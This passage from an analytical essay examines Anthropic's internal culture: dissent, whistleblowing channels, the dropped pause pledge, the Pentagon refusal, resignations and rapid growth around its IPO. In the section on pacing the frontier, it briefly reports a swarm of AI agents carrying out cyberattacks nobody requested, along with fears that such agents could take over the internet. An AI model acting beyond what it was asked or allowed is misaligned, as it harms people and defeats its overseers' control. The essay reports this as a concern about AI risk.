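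The same could be true of any charity, church or government department, so Gurley's remark is a reason to watch Anthropic closely rather than evidence that it has done anything wrong. The former employee's account is better evidence because it comes from inside the company. But the Post's sources are a tiny fraction of a staff of 5,300 and chose to talk to a reporter, so their accounts can show that the belief exists at Anthropic but not how many people hold it.

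### Zarkesh on distrust of rivals

Shaya Zarkesh gives the most careful account of how intelligent people could keep such a belief. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, did AI research, then led an internal research infrastructure team, and left about three months before he published his criticisms. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he still thinks Anthropic hires altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world.

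He worries that Anthropic's people have a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI, because the company justifies building the most advanced models largely by saying that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. The more charitably they think of OpenAI, the weaker that justification becomes. He felt the same pressure himself. Someone who took the job to do good will find it very uncomfortable to consider that the work may be doing harm.

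Zarkesh writes that biases are hard to recognise among well-meaning people who share them, and that he didn't fully see his own motivated reasoning until he had left Anthropic. He doesn't describe anybody silencing him. An anonymous survey would have missed his motivated reasoning, because he wasn't hiding his opinion. 凤凰网 reports that he used to call the culture a "hive mind" when he worked there, and that he now urges his former colleagues to talk to people elsewhere in the industry.

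The distrust he describes goes back to the founding. Someone who often talked to the co-founders at the time told Weinberg and colleagues that opposition to OpenAI, and to Altman in particular, had strongly united the co-founders and was "an incredibly productive rallying cry". In Schein's terms, this assumption helped the group succeed early on, and members pass such assumptions on to newcomers without rechecking them.

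The founders could still be right about OpenAI, even if their belief is convenient, since they had worked there. Zarkesh may also have picked up new biases from the hundreds of conversations he has had since leaving, many of them with employees of rival labs, and people who quit a job have a motive to conclude that they were right to quit. Even so, his advice is easy to follow and would be useful whichever side is correct, because Anthropic's employees can't easily judge how careful OpenAI's employees are if they seldom talk to them.

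Other people use "hive mind" as a compliment. *The Anthropic Hive Mind* (2026), an essay by an engineer who once worked at Google, calls the people he has met from Anthropic "the best of the best of the best". He describes the whole essay as hunches and vibes, so it is good evidence of how impressive they seem from outside but little evidence of how they disagree.

### Vendrov on losing arguments

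Ivan Vendrov's memoir comes much closer to describing hidden disagreement. Vendrov held a junior job at Anthropic from October 2022 to May 2023, and his office had about forty people when he started. He warns that he remembers emotionally intense moments best, that he kept within the spirit of his confidentiality agreements, and that he has very little idea what the company is like now.

By November 2022 he thought Anthropic's overall research plan for making AI safe didn't make sense. But his colleagues were brilliant, the leaders were "very responsive to criticism", and he knew he tended to like his own grand theories too much, so he suppressed his doubts. In December he felt instinctively that the company wasn't doing what mattered, but he couldn't win any of the arguments. When he told his manager that he wasn't getting to work on projects he believed in, the manager suggested working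 longer hours so that he could do both.

Nobody in this account punished Vendrov for disagreeing. He lost, or expected to lose, and concluded that he needed better arguments. That is partly how debate should work. But people who argue well aren't always right, and a new employee with a vague worry will usually lose to colleagues who have spent years defending their position. A company that prides itself on open argument can therefore miss warnings from people who can't yet explain what is bothering them.

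Mrinank Sharma, another former employee, led the Safeguards Research Team before resigning. He wrote that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. That sounds more like ordinary business pressure than a demand to agree with anyone.

### The "cult" charge

The word "cult" in the Post's article comes from a text message that an Anthropic hiring manager sent to a candidate who had failed the culture interview. The manager called the interview "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". The Post saw a screenshot, so there is little doubt about the words, and a hiring manager knows the process well. But people make jokes like this about jobs they enjoy, and to console friends who have just missed out. The text shows that at least one person who chose new employees thought the interview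 tested for devotion as well as good values.

One major investor told Weinberg and colleagues that Amodei is "more of a religious leader than he is a CEO". In the article, the remark follows a description of how he leads through writing and leaves most of the management to Daniela. The investor may only have meant that division of roles, rather than that employees obey him without question. Investors also see far more of Amodei than of his staff, so they are poorly placed to tell whether engineers feel free to contradict him.

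Weinberg and colleagues write that Amodei's leadership has produced a "bunkerlike mentality" that confuses outsiders and makes employees intensely loyal. One former employee told them that staff saw the work as a "once-in-a-civilization opportunity". That belief could make an objection feel petty. An engineer who thinks the company has only a few years to affect the whole future may hesitate to delay a launch because of unease.

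The British columnist Matthew d'Ancona goes further in *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (2026), describing hubris presented as morality and a group whose presumption can lead it to "cult-like and even explicitly religious places". He wrote the column as an outside critic just after the IPO, and it gives his opinion of the company's moral character more than it describes how staff treat one another.

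Taken literally, the charge that Anthropic is a cult is weak. Cults usually cut members off from outsiders and make it very hard to leave. Anthropic's employees read what newspapers write about them, and Vendrov and Zarkesh both left and published criticisms under their own names, with Zarkesh also praising Amodei. But Zarkesh also notes that few people leave, and the former employee cited by the Post asked for anonymity to avoid retaliation by the company. Even if that fear is unjustified, it would discourage people from speaking publicly.

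### Arguing with Dario

Several people say employees can and do contradict Amodei. AllMind's *‘Argue with Dario’* reports that Anthropic's head of growth has said the company encourages people to challenge Amodei publicly on Slack. Someone close to Amodei told Weinberg and colleagues that an employee can argue with him there and "he'll respond in good faith as a peer".

Both of these witnesses have reasons to speak well of the company. The executive promotes it whenever he talks about it in public, and the boss's friend is unlikely to have suffered for disagreeing with him. Vendrov's remark that the leaders responded well to criticism deserves more weight, because he was unhappy, had already left, and had nothing obvious to gain from saying it. But he was describing a company less than a tenth of its present size, so his remark is weaker evidence about the company today.

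Anthropic has also hired people who criticise it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important part in human extinction or loss of control. He showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, but wrote that he was speaking only for himself. A company that insisted on conformity would probably not have hired him. However, a well-known philosopher with other options risks less by being frank than an engineer two months into a first job.

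Amodei seems comfortable with criticism from outside too. In October 2026 he replied at length to Nathan Calvin, who works for the AI policy group Encode and had attacked several of the company's decisions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply. Amodei wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size weren't harshly criticised almost every day. He conceded some mistakes and defended the overall strategy. Mowshowitz disagreed with parts of the reply but called it "amazingly great" that Amodei had answered directly. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

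None of this shows that staff have changed Amodei's mind, which would be the best evidence that the arguments matter. In the clearest internal disagreement in the profile, he overruled the finance team. The team complained in 2025 that filters for blocking conversations about biological weapons were expensive to run and reduced profit margins, and Amodei told them the filters were necessary for safety.

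That story is encouraging about his priorities, and it shows that people were willing to complain. But the objectors wanted to save money, and a chief executive can easily answer that by appealing to safety when safety is the company's mission. It would be harder if employees thought a profitable model was too dangerous and he wanted to release it. If he backed down and the objectors were later promoted, Anthropic would have a very good answer to its critics. Such cases may well exist, and the company could describe a few without revealing secrets.

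### Research on speaking up

Amy Edmondson, a professor at Harvard Business School, studies psychological safety, the shared belief among members of a team that they can take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake or disagreeing, without suffering for it. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company through interviews, observation and surveys. Teams with more psychological safety did more to learn, for example by asking for feedback and discussing errors, and people outside the teams who knew their work rated their performance higher.

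The study covered one company, and its survey couldn't rule out that doing well makes a team feel safe. Later research has found similar links in many other workplaces. A shared mission isn't enough to make a team feel safe, because two engineers can both want AI to go well while one is afraid to tell the other that an experiment was badly designed.

Employees at ordinary companies commonly keep concerns from their bosses. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from several industries. They found that 85% had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss, most often for fear of being seen in a bad light. With only 40 interviews, the exact percentage means little, but it would be very surprising if nobody at Anthropic had ever held back a concern.

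In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), James Detert and Edmondson looked at the unspoken rules behind this silence. Many employees believed that they shouldn't embarrass the boss in public, or that they needed solid data or a solution before speaking up. Arguing with Amodei on Slack breaks the first rule in front of thousands of colleagues. Some people will enjoy that, but others will need a private way to disagree. Vendrov's decision to look for stronger evidence seems to fit the second rule.

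One person who openly disagrees may do more to encourage dissent than an invitation to disagree. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, students had to say which of three lines matched another in length, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. The students went along with the group in about 37% of their answers. When one other person gave the right answer, they went along only about a quarter as often. Judging lines among strangers is very different from questioning a company's strategy, but the result suggests that one critic who stays and does well could encourage many others to speak up.

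### How good the groupthink evidence is

Critics of close-knit companies often mention groupthink. The psychologist Irving Janis, who made the term famous in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), used it for cases where a close group's wish for unanimity stops its members from judging the alternatives realistically. He compared disasters such as the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961 with successes such as the handling of the Cuban missile crisis a year later.

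Janis's case studies are a weak test of groupthink, because he knew how each decision had turned out when he chose and described it. Someone who looks for suppressed doubts after a disaster will probably find some, but could easily overlook the same doubts before a success.

Experiments have given the theory only partial support. In *A Laboratory Test of Some Implications of Janis's Groupthink Hypothesis* (1977), Matie Flowers varied how well group members knew one another and how their leader behaved. Groups whose leader pushed a particular solution from the start proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. The members' closeness made no clear difference, although Janis had thought it central.

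Brian Mullen and colleagues combined a number of such tests in *Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision Making* (1994). Groups tended to make worse decisions when their members were close because they liked one another, and better ones when commitment to the task held them together. This favours Amodei, since a shared mission is a commitment to a task. But Anthropic's early staff came largely from one small social world, so they were probably also close because they liked one another, which makes the finding less reassuring.

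Flowers's result matters more for the fortnightly talk. Amodei tells everyone what he thinks and then takes questions, which works for explaining a decision but is a poor way to find out whether it is wrong. He could ask for objections first on subjects he hasn't settled. He did something close to this in 2026, when Anthropic's economists presented their work on the singularity. Weinberg and colleagues report that he waited until they had finished before telling them that their results matched what he already thought. But he writes and talks about the subject so often that they must have known roughly what he expected.

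### Where employees can complain

Employees who don't want to argue on Slack have other ways to raise concerns about AI safety. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three main channels: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of the company's services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. A co-founder had already mentioned an anonymous line for such breaches in 2024.

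Outsiders couldn't read the rules for these channels until recently. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (November 2025) found that Anthropic had no public whistleblower policy, although the company had told the institute about its protections against retaliation and for external reporting. Anthropic has since published a policy on breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, says employees can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool. The policy seems to extend to research partners and organisations that test the models.

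AIWI also points out that the document isn't a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic handles other kinds of misconduct, including breaches of law unrelated to the Responsible Scaling Policy, under internal policies that it hadn't published when AIWI wrote its analysis.

The anonymous channel is also limited to reporting breaches of rules that Anthropic wrote itself. When the company loosened the policy in 2026, it presumably permitted some things that employees could once have reported. An employee who thinks the new rules are reckless has nothing to report, because the company is following them. The best option left is to raise the objection in the general forum or argue with Amodei, where the employee's anonymity may be less protected.

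A low number of complaints also wouldn't show that all is well. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Edmondson's earlier study of eight hospital units, found that the units with better leadership and relationships recorded more medication errors. She concluded that their nurses were more willing to report mistakes, rather than more likely to make them. Eight units is a very small sample, but any reporting line has the same problem. If Anthropic received no reports in a year, that could mean that nothing went wrong or that people didn't trust the channel.

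People may prefer to complain openly. One Anthropic employee has written that if he suspected a breach, he would in practice post about it in whichever Slack channel seemed most suitable. That is a good sign about his own team, but weak evidence about people whose managers are the problem. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know or understand their employers' whistleblowing policies, but that claim covers the whole industry.

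Employees who report wrongdoing have some legal protection regardless of what Anthropic promises. The Information reports that American federal rules forbid retaliation against them, and that California's AI safety law SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act contain specific protections for people at AI companies. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and others have lobbied against laws containing such protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. But Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic had played a key role in passing SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version. Both accounts could be true if the company opposed other bills or particular clauses, but it would be easier to believe that Anthropic welcomes dissent if it had supported these protections throughout.

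### What people sign when they leave

Some companies have departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to criticise the company. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had required people who left to sign one or lose shares they had already earned. That summer an Anthropic co-founder said publicly that Anthropic had never tied such agreements to shares employees had already earned. It had, however, included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said this conflicted with Anthropic's mission, that the company was removing the terms, and that it wouldn't enforce old agreements against anyone raising a safety concern.

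This is clearly better than what OpenAI had been doing, though Anthropic started removing the terms only after OpenAI's had caused a scandal. The promise not to enforce old agreements covered concerns about safety, so a former employee who wanted to criticise something else, such as how a manager treated people, would have to guess whether that counted as safety.

Confidentiality agreements still apply, and Vendrov wrote his memoir with his own agreement in mind. A company with valuable secrets needs them, but they make some criticisms much harder to support. For example, a former researcher can say that Anthropic takes too many risks but may be unable to describe the experiment that convinced them.

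Current employees have more to lose. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and the same is presumably true of Anthropic's American staff. Someone with several million dollars in unvested shares could lose them if dismissed. Anthropic could make employees less afraid to speak up by promising in writing that anyone it dismisses after a good-faith safety complaint will keep vesting until an independent person has reviewed the case.

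## Whether the company's actions match its words

A written promise to protect employees who complain does little if they don't expect the company to keep it. Amodei thinks Anthropic's culture works largely because staff believe its leaders are sincere about the mission. In 2026, employees had several chances to compare what the leaders had said with what they did.

People are sincere if they mean what they say at the time, and consistent if they later act on it. A founder who promises never to sell the family firm, means it, and sells ten years later to avoid bankruptcy was sincere but inconsistent. If he had kept his word and let the firm collapse, he would have been consistent too, but probably wrong. Employees can see whether their leaders are consistent, but they have to infer sincerity, and they may not learn for years whether the leaders were right.

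### The dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted mainly of if-then rules. If a model became good enough at, say, helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. If it couldn't do that in time, it would pause.

Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. It also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that a company acting alone would find the strictest requirements very hard, perhaps impossible, to meet. One example was protection against the most capable government hackers, which the research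 institute RAND had called "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the argument that if one careful developer pauses while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. So the new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

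Anthropic still promises to delay very capable models if it has a clear lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, or if all its competitors at that level can make a strong case that their own models are safe. The first condition is hard to imagine with OpenAI and Google so close behind, and the second requires the rest of the industry to behave well first. Neither covers a close race in which nobody is careful enough, which is the situation that worries people most.

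The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level without equivalent ones. They add that Anthropic gave people the impression that the pledge was binding and failed to correct it. But the company didn't weaken any protection already in place, and Williams and Freund came to view the update more favourably after studying it.

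Some Anthropic employees had helped create that impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes an old exchange in which Evan Hubinger, who now leads the company's alignment science, scolded a critic for doubting that the policy committed Anthropic to pausing. (Alignment means making an AI system's aims match what people intend.) Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he couldn't give in to the Sirens.

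The staff who responded in public mostly defended the change. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, wrote, "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point." He called that sad but thought the new commitments still had some weight. Hubinger said he had claimed only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they couldn't move. He also said people should now put less faith in the theory behind such policies.

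Hubinger's distinction is correct, but it doesn't help much. People who hear that a company has committed to pausing will assume it can't cancel the commitment when pausing becomes inconvenient. The employees who had vouched for the policy lost some credibility, often with friends in the AI safety world, and will probably be slower to vouch for the leadership's next promise.

The new policy does give staff one useful way to check on the company. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead with them. It promises to share the complete version with employees who have regular clearance, which would let many staff see whether the public version leaves out anything important.

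Anthropic lists three more versions of the rules between 2 April and 26 May 2026. Frequent revision makes sense when the technology changes this fast, but employees can't rely on a rule for long if the company might rewrite it next month.

### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

On the day Anthropic dropped its pledge, news broke that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was pressing the company to give the military unrestricted use of Claude. Anthropic probably didn't drop the pledge in response, though readers could easily conclude that it did from Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, which reports the two events together. The new policy was a complete rewrite, which Anthropic could hardly have produced in a day. The pledge also concerned the training and release of new models, while the Pentagon wanted to change how the military could use existing ones.

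In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon had never included the two uses it refused to allow, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. He didn't object to autonomous weapons in principle, but thought current models were too unreliable to control them. Officials had threatened to label the company a supply chain risk and to force it to cooperate under a law meant for national emergencies. He replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request", and the federal ban came the next day.

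Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, only about 1% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Amodei was risking far more than the contract, because the supply chain label could drive away any customer that also did business with the military, and he couldn't have known how many would leave.

This is probably the best evidence of the year that Anthropic's leaders keep to their limits under pressure. Employees could watch the company refuse and see what happened to it, so they didn't have to trust a promise about the future. Mowshowitz, who criticised the policy change at length, gave Anthropic credit for the refusal. He has more hope for a lab that takes a stand now than for one that says it will later.

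The memo Amodei sent that evening was full of insults about OpenAI, and when it leaked, it made the refusal look less principled to some outsiders. But his anger at a rival doesn't show that he was insincere about surveillance, and he had refused the Pentagon's terms before OpenAI announced its deal.

### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to sell its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. It said the model was so good at hacking that releasing it widely would be dangerous. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

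No published rule seems to have forced this decision. Williams and Freund note that the February policy had removed its references to cyber operations, so Anthropic was more careful than its written thresholds required. That is useful evidence for employees who feared that, without a pause pledge, Anthropic would release anything it could sell.

The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but couldn't tell how much better the model was at finding them. So the danger was real, though Anthropic may have overstated part of it.

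The restriction was also fairly short. Anthropic delayed general sales by about two months while it built protections, then on 9 June launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Such a delay is roughly what a careful company should do, but it is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a product.

### Two resignations

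Two employees who resigned in 2026 thought the company was falling short in ways these decisions didn't address. Mrinank Sharma announced his departure on 9 February, two weeks before Anthropic dropped its pledge. In his letter to colleagues, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself, at Anthropic and in wider society, "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026), which doesn't name him, reports that he left partly to write poetry.

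Sharma didn't accuse anyone of lying or describe a particular decision he opposed. As head of the Safeguards Research Team, he may have known that the policy was about to change, but he didn't mention the change. He seems to have been describing sincere people who find it hard to be consistent, and he included himself.

Jacob Coxon was much blunter. He was a 27-year-old researcher in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and resigned on 8 September. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years in total, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly." Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, adds that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake.

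Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a technology blogger's post, relays a report that he joined in July, which would mean he stayed about two months. Either way, he gave up a potentially valuable stake, so he probably wasn't exaggerating for money, but he hadn't had long to learn how the company makes decisions.

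He also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that it would. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. He thought his colleagues took the danger seriously but would still take too many risks.

He does address sincerity in one post, where he wrote that AI executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and "express fear privately". That may be true of some executives, but it doesn't describe Amodei well. He has publicly put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%, about the same as in his 2022 memo to staff.

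Coxon's former colleagues responded openly. Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Stanciuc reports that Hubinger thought the company was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to paddo, two other researchers at the company, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account broadly accurate.

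At most companies, a senior employee who publicly agreed with a departing critic two months before a stock-market listing would expect trouble. Hubinger evidently felt able to do it under his own name, which supports Amodei's claim that people at Anthropic can speak frankly. It also means the leadership isn't hiding the most serious charge in Coxon's thread from staff. Many employees already believe the work could kill everyone, and they stay because they think the alternative is worse.

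### Calling for a slower pace

Five days after Coxon resigned, Amodei said in a CNN interview that he and Coxon agreed on far more than they disagreed on. He had published an essay on the same problem a day earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he wrote that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, including at Anthropic. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

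Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, then democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and finally their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. He stressed that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

Paddo thinks Amodei agreed with Coxon about the problem but then proposed the opposite solution. Coxon had suggested that solving it might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, and had argued that no private company should launch the last stage of AI development from its own Slack. Amodei left Anthropic in charge of its own pace until governments act.

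The political scientist Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei means what he writes but that his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf also doubts that the evaluators can stay independent. If Anthropic or its investors pay them as much as Anthropic's engineers earn, they depend on the company's money, and if they earn a fifth of that, many will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic.

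Karpf's objection to the listing is fair but not decisive. Amodei thinks safety-minded people need to run a leading company, and a leading company needs enormous sums for computing power. Someone who sincerely believes that would list the company. But the money also pays for faster progress, so an employee who read the September essay could reasonably ask how much of the $93.5 billion from the IPO would go towards making models safer and how much towards making them more capable.

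On 30 November, eleven days after trading began, Amodei published a second essay proposing a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the most advanced models. He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators since September, so the company has at least started on the one promise it could keep without others acting too.

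He also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of the mission. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, but added that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever ceased to believe that AI can be built safely. This resembles the pledge that Anthropic dropped in February, but it states no threshold. Only Anthropic's leaders could tell whether their belief had changed, and they would have strong reasons to keep it.

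### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day Anthropic set its IPO price, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the central complaint is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the dropped pledge. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

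Some of the anger comes from former allies. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day trading began.

In response to this kind of criticism, Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to show careful AI development can succeed commercially and to make safety something companies compete on. "We remain true to our vision," the spokesperson said. This is close to corpo speak, because it restates the strategy without addressing the complaint about racing. Hubinger and Amodei had both discussed that complaint far more frankly in September.

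The statement is mainly about whether Anthropic is safe, not whether its leaders are sincere, and a company can sincerely try to be careful and still be dangerous. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they presumably signed for different reasons. But many of Anthropic's early employees came from the safety community, and it must be harder for them to trust the leadership's judgement when people they respect have publicly rejected it.

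### Whether costly choices prove sincerity

Amodei's best reply to his critics is that Anthropic has paid for its principles. Such choices are costly signals, like the early employees' charity pledges. How much they reveal depends on how likely a leader who only cared about money would have been to make the same choice. For an employee who is weighing the two possibilities,

odds of sincerity after the choice = odds before × P(choice | sincere) / P(choice | insincere).

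Suppose the employee starts out 50% confident that Amodei is sincere, and thinks a sincere leader had a 90% chance of refusing the Pentagon's terms and an insincere one had a 30% chance. The refusal should then raise the employee's confidence to 75%. But if refusing was also good for business, an insincere leader might have had a 70% chance of refusing, and the employee's confidence should rise only to 56%.

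Axios has noted that some of Anthropic's apparently costly choices may have raised its revenue. The refusal brought the company a lot of favourable attention, and within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. The table compares the likely costs of three choices with what Anthropic may have gained from them.

| Choice | Likely cost | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | A contract worth up to $200 million, and customers scared off by the government's label | New users, and recruits who admired the refusal |
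| Restricting Mythos | About two months of general sales | Publicity for a powerful model, and goodwill from the organisations that got it early |
| Admitting embedded evaluators | Staff time, and the risk that outsiders find something embarrassing | A better reputation before the IPO, and possible rules that rivals would find harder to meet |

In the Pentagon case, the gains were much less certain than the losses. An adviser who cared only about profit would probably have told Amodei to settle quietly, because few companies benefit from a public fight with the government of their largest market. The Mythos decision is weaker evidence, because a very capable model is expensive to run, and a company short of computing power might have limited access anyway and given safety as the reason.

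Mowshowitz (2026) takes a similar view of Anthropic's whole record in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes circumstances that outsiders can't easily see force its decision. Employees may be able to tell these cases apart because some of them saw the discussions beforehand. If Amodei argued for refusing the Pentagon when everyone expected it to hurt the business, gaining customers afterward doesn't make his decision less sincere.

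Even a choice that requires a great sacrifice proves sincerity only about the issue involved. Amodei could care deeply about preventing mass surveillance and still give in to competition over how fast to train the next model. When the Pentagon asked Anthropic to do something the company considered wrong, it could simply say no. It is much harder to say where to stop in a race, because each step looks small and a rival seems about to take it anyway.

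### Whether a changed promise proves insincerity

The opposite argument is that Anthropic never meant its promise, because it benefited from making it and dropped it before keeping it required a sacrifice. Employees can weigh this argument in the same way. A sincere leader might well abandon a pledge that no competitor had matched and that seemed likely to make the world less safe. If the chance of abandoning it is 60% for a sincere leader and 95% for an insincere one, an employee who started out 50% confident that the leaders were sincere should drop to 39%. The change is therefore only weak evidence against them. An employee who also gave full weight to the refusal, which came two days later, would end up at about 65%.

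The timing supports both sides. Anthropic changed the policy openly before it had to break it, and Mowshowitz thinks this showed more integrity than quietly breaking it later. Williams and Freund point out that the old rules also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could have triggered a very expensive pause. A dishonest company could have kept the pledge, and the credit for it, by always claiming that its latest model fell just short of the threshold.

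But neither of Anthropic's main reasons was new. AI companies were already competing fiercely in 2023, and nobody could count on strict regulation. Anthropic writes that it knew then that the highest requirements would probably be difficult or impossible to meet alone, and that it hoped governments would step in by the time those requirements mattered. The employees who told outsiders that the policy kept the company from backing out were probably sincere, but the leadership should have corrected them, because the commitment depended on governments acting as Anthropic hoped.

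This had happened before. Mowshowitz recalls that people at Anthropic used to reassure outsiders that the company wouldn't advance the frontier of AI capabilities. It later did, and then said it had never promised not to. One such misunderstanding could be an accident, but after two, employees have good reason to ask for important promises in writing, with the exceptions in the main text instead of a footnote.

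If missing regulation was really the obstacle, Anthropic should also have worked hard to get it. Williams and Freund thought in March that it had done less than its own argument implied it should. Axios reported in February that Anthropic had donated $20 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but that is very little for a company with billions in revenue. Amodei went further in the November essay, writing that a federal law should leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas and shouldn't weaken companies' existing liability for harm. Mowshowitz, who is usually hard on Anthropic, strongly agreed with both positions.

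Anthropic could make its next promise easier to believe. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy and is married to Daniela Amodei, has said that he keeps a document describing when he would think a unilateral pause was a good idea. If Dario wrote his own and shared it with the whole staff, employees could tell whether his conditions had been met without guessing what he believed. He could still change his mind, but he would have to explain to thousands of people what had changed.

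## Keeping a culture through growth and a stock-market listing

Most of the employees who would judge Amodei's explanations are new to the company. Rapid hiring dilutes a company's culture when newcomers arrive faster than they absorb its habits, because the share of staff who know those habits shrinks even if nobody leaves. The IPO adds more pressure, because Anthropic now has public investors to satisfy and employees who could break the law by trading on what Amodei tells them.

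### Dilution

People hired since February made up at least 53% of the staff by the end of September 2026. The true share was higher, because the company also replaced people who left. If people left at the rate implied by SignalFire's older figure of 80% retention over two years, about 170 of February's 2,500 employees had gone by then, and newcomers made up 56% of the staff.

How much this matters depends on how long people take to learn the culture. If a company's headcount grows at a steady rate *g* per month and newcomers need *T* months to learn, the share of staff who are still learning is, ignoring departures,

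1 − e^(−*gT*).

Anthropic grew by about 10% a month between February and September. At that rate, if newcomers need six months to learn the culture, 45% of the staff are still learning it at any time, and if they need a year, 70% are. At 2% growth a month, only 21% would still be learning, even if it took a year. This share depends only on the growth rate *g* multiplied by the learning time *T*, so halving the growth rate helps as much as teaching people twice as fast.

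Anthropic has been through this before. Each row of the table covers a year, except the last, which covers seven and a half months.

| Period | Staff at start | Staff at end | Newcomers' share at end, at least | Newcomers per founder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (apparently) | 85 | 300 | 72% | 31 |
| 2024 | 300 | 940 | 68% | 91 |
| 2025 | 940 | 2,300 | 59% | 194 |
| February to September 2026 | 2,500 | 5,300 | 53% | 400 |

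Most of Anthropic's staff were newcomers at the end of every year from 2023, so a high share of newcomers can't by itself have ruined the culture. But a founder who could get to know 31 new people in a year can't get to know 400 in seven months. People who joined only a year or two ago now do most of the teaching. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's senior leaders like to compare Amodei to a lighthouse, because he gives a great deal of attention to whichever part of the company he focuses on. As the company grows, each person waits longer for that attention.

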